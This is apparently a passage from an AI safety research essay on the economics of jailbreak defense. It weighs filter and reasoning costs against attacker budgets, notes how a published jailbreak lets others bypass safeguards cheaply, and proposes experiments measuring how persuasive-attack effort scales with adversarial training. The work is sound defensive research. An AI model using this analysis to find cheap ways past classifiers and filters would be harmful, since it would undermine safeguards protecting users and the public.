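If a company spends $1 billion a year running its models, a filter that increases computation by 1% costs it $10 million a year, even if nobody attacks. If the filter raises the price of a jailbreak from $300 to $3,000, each attacker pays $2,700 more. About 3,700 attackers a year would have to pay the higher price for their added costs to match the company's.

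The company's aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker can gain, not to match attackers' spending. A scam that would earn $1,000 isn't worth a $3,000 jailbreak, but someone trying to build a weapon might pay many times that. A filter that deters petty criminals can therefore fail to stop a determined group. This is one reason to spend the most on defending the few subjects where a single successful attack could do enormous damage.

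Developers can lower the cost per query by spending more only on queries that look suspicious. The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system passed about 5.5% of traffic to a more expensive classifier. If a company used a similar first stage to decide which queries get ten times the usual reasoning, its reasoning bill would rise by about 50%, compared with 900% if every query got it. This works only if the first stage detects the attack, which is hard because a good persuasive message looks like an ordinary request.

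Attackers can also spread their effort across many targets, because they only have to train an attacking model or work out a method once. After someone publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer fixes the weakness, so the effort needed for the first success overstates what later attackers need.

Training adds nothing to the cost of a query, but the developer must repeat it for each new model, and a slope below 1 means that doubling the attacker's cost takes more than twice as much training. A developer can add filters and reasoning within weeks, but their cost grows with the number of users. A company with a billion users may therefore find it cheaper to train heavily, while a small company with a few high-risk customers may do better to pay to check each query more thoroughly.

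### Measuring the exchange rate for persuasion

Nobody has published a plot like Howe and colleagues' for persuasive attacks. A laboratory could make one by training models of at least three sizes from one family, each against persuasive attackers with four budgets, where each budget is four times the last. The largest budget would then be 64 times the smallest. Over that range, the effort needed for a successful attack would rise 64-fold if the slope were 1, but only eightfold if it were 0.5. These results should be easy to tell apart even if individual runs vary a lot.

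After training, the researchers would freeze each model and test it against a new attacker that had played no part in the model's training. They would increase the attacker's budget until it succeeded on 2% of the goals, and then on 50%, since a defense might stop the easy attacks without affecting the hard ones. The budget should include the attacker's training, failed runs, messages to the target and the judge's computation. The attacker's messages would have to be readable, with no forged formatting or fake reasoning.

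The defended models would also have to stay equally useful, so the researchers could set a limit on refusals of harmless requests and discard any model that exceeded it. People should check the apparent successes, because at a target of 2% a few mistakes by an automated judge could change the result.

Repeating the test with stronger attacker models would show whether the slope depends on the capability gap between attacker and defender. Repeating it with more reasoning or better filters instead of more training would show how much of each defense is needed to offset a given increase in attack effort. The researchers should also report how much computation each defense uses per ordinary query. Tests with human attackers, with effort measured in hours of work instead of computation, would be a useful check.

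OpenAI is probably closest to being able to test how the effort needed for a persuasive attack changes with self-play training. It has already trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three attackers of different strength, so it has most of what it needs. It would still have to vary the amount of training and bring in outside attackers. If the effort these attackers needed to succeed rose at least as fast as the amount of training, developers would have good reason to keep scaling up self-play. If it rose more slowly at every model size, but larger models started from a higher level, developers could keep up only by continuing to build larger models. If it hardly rose at all, the computation would do more good in filters and monitoring than in more training.
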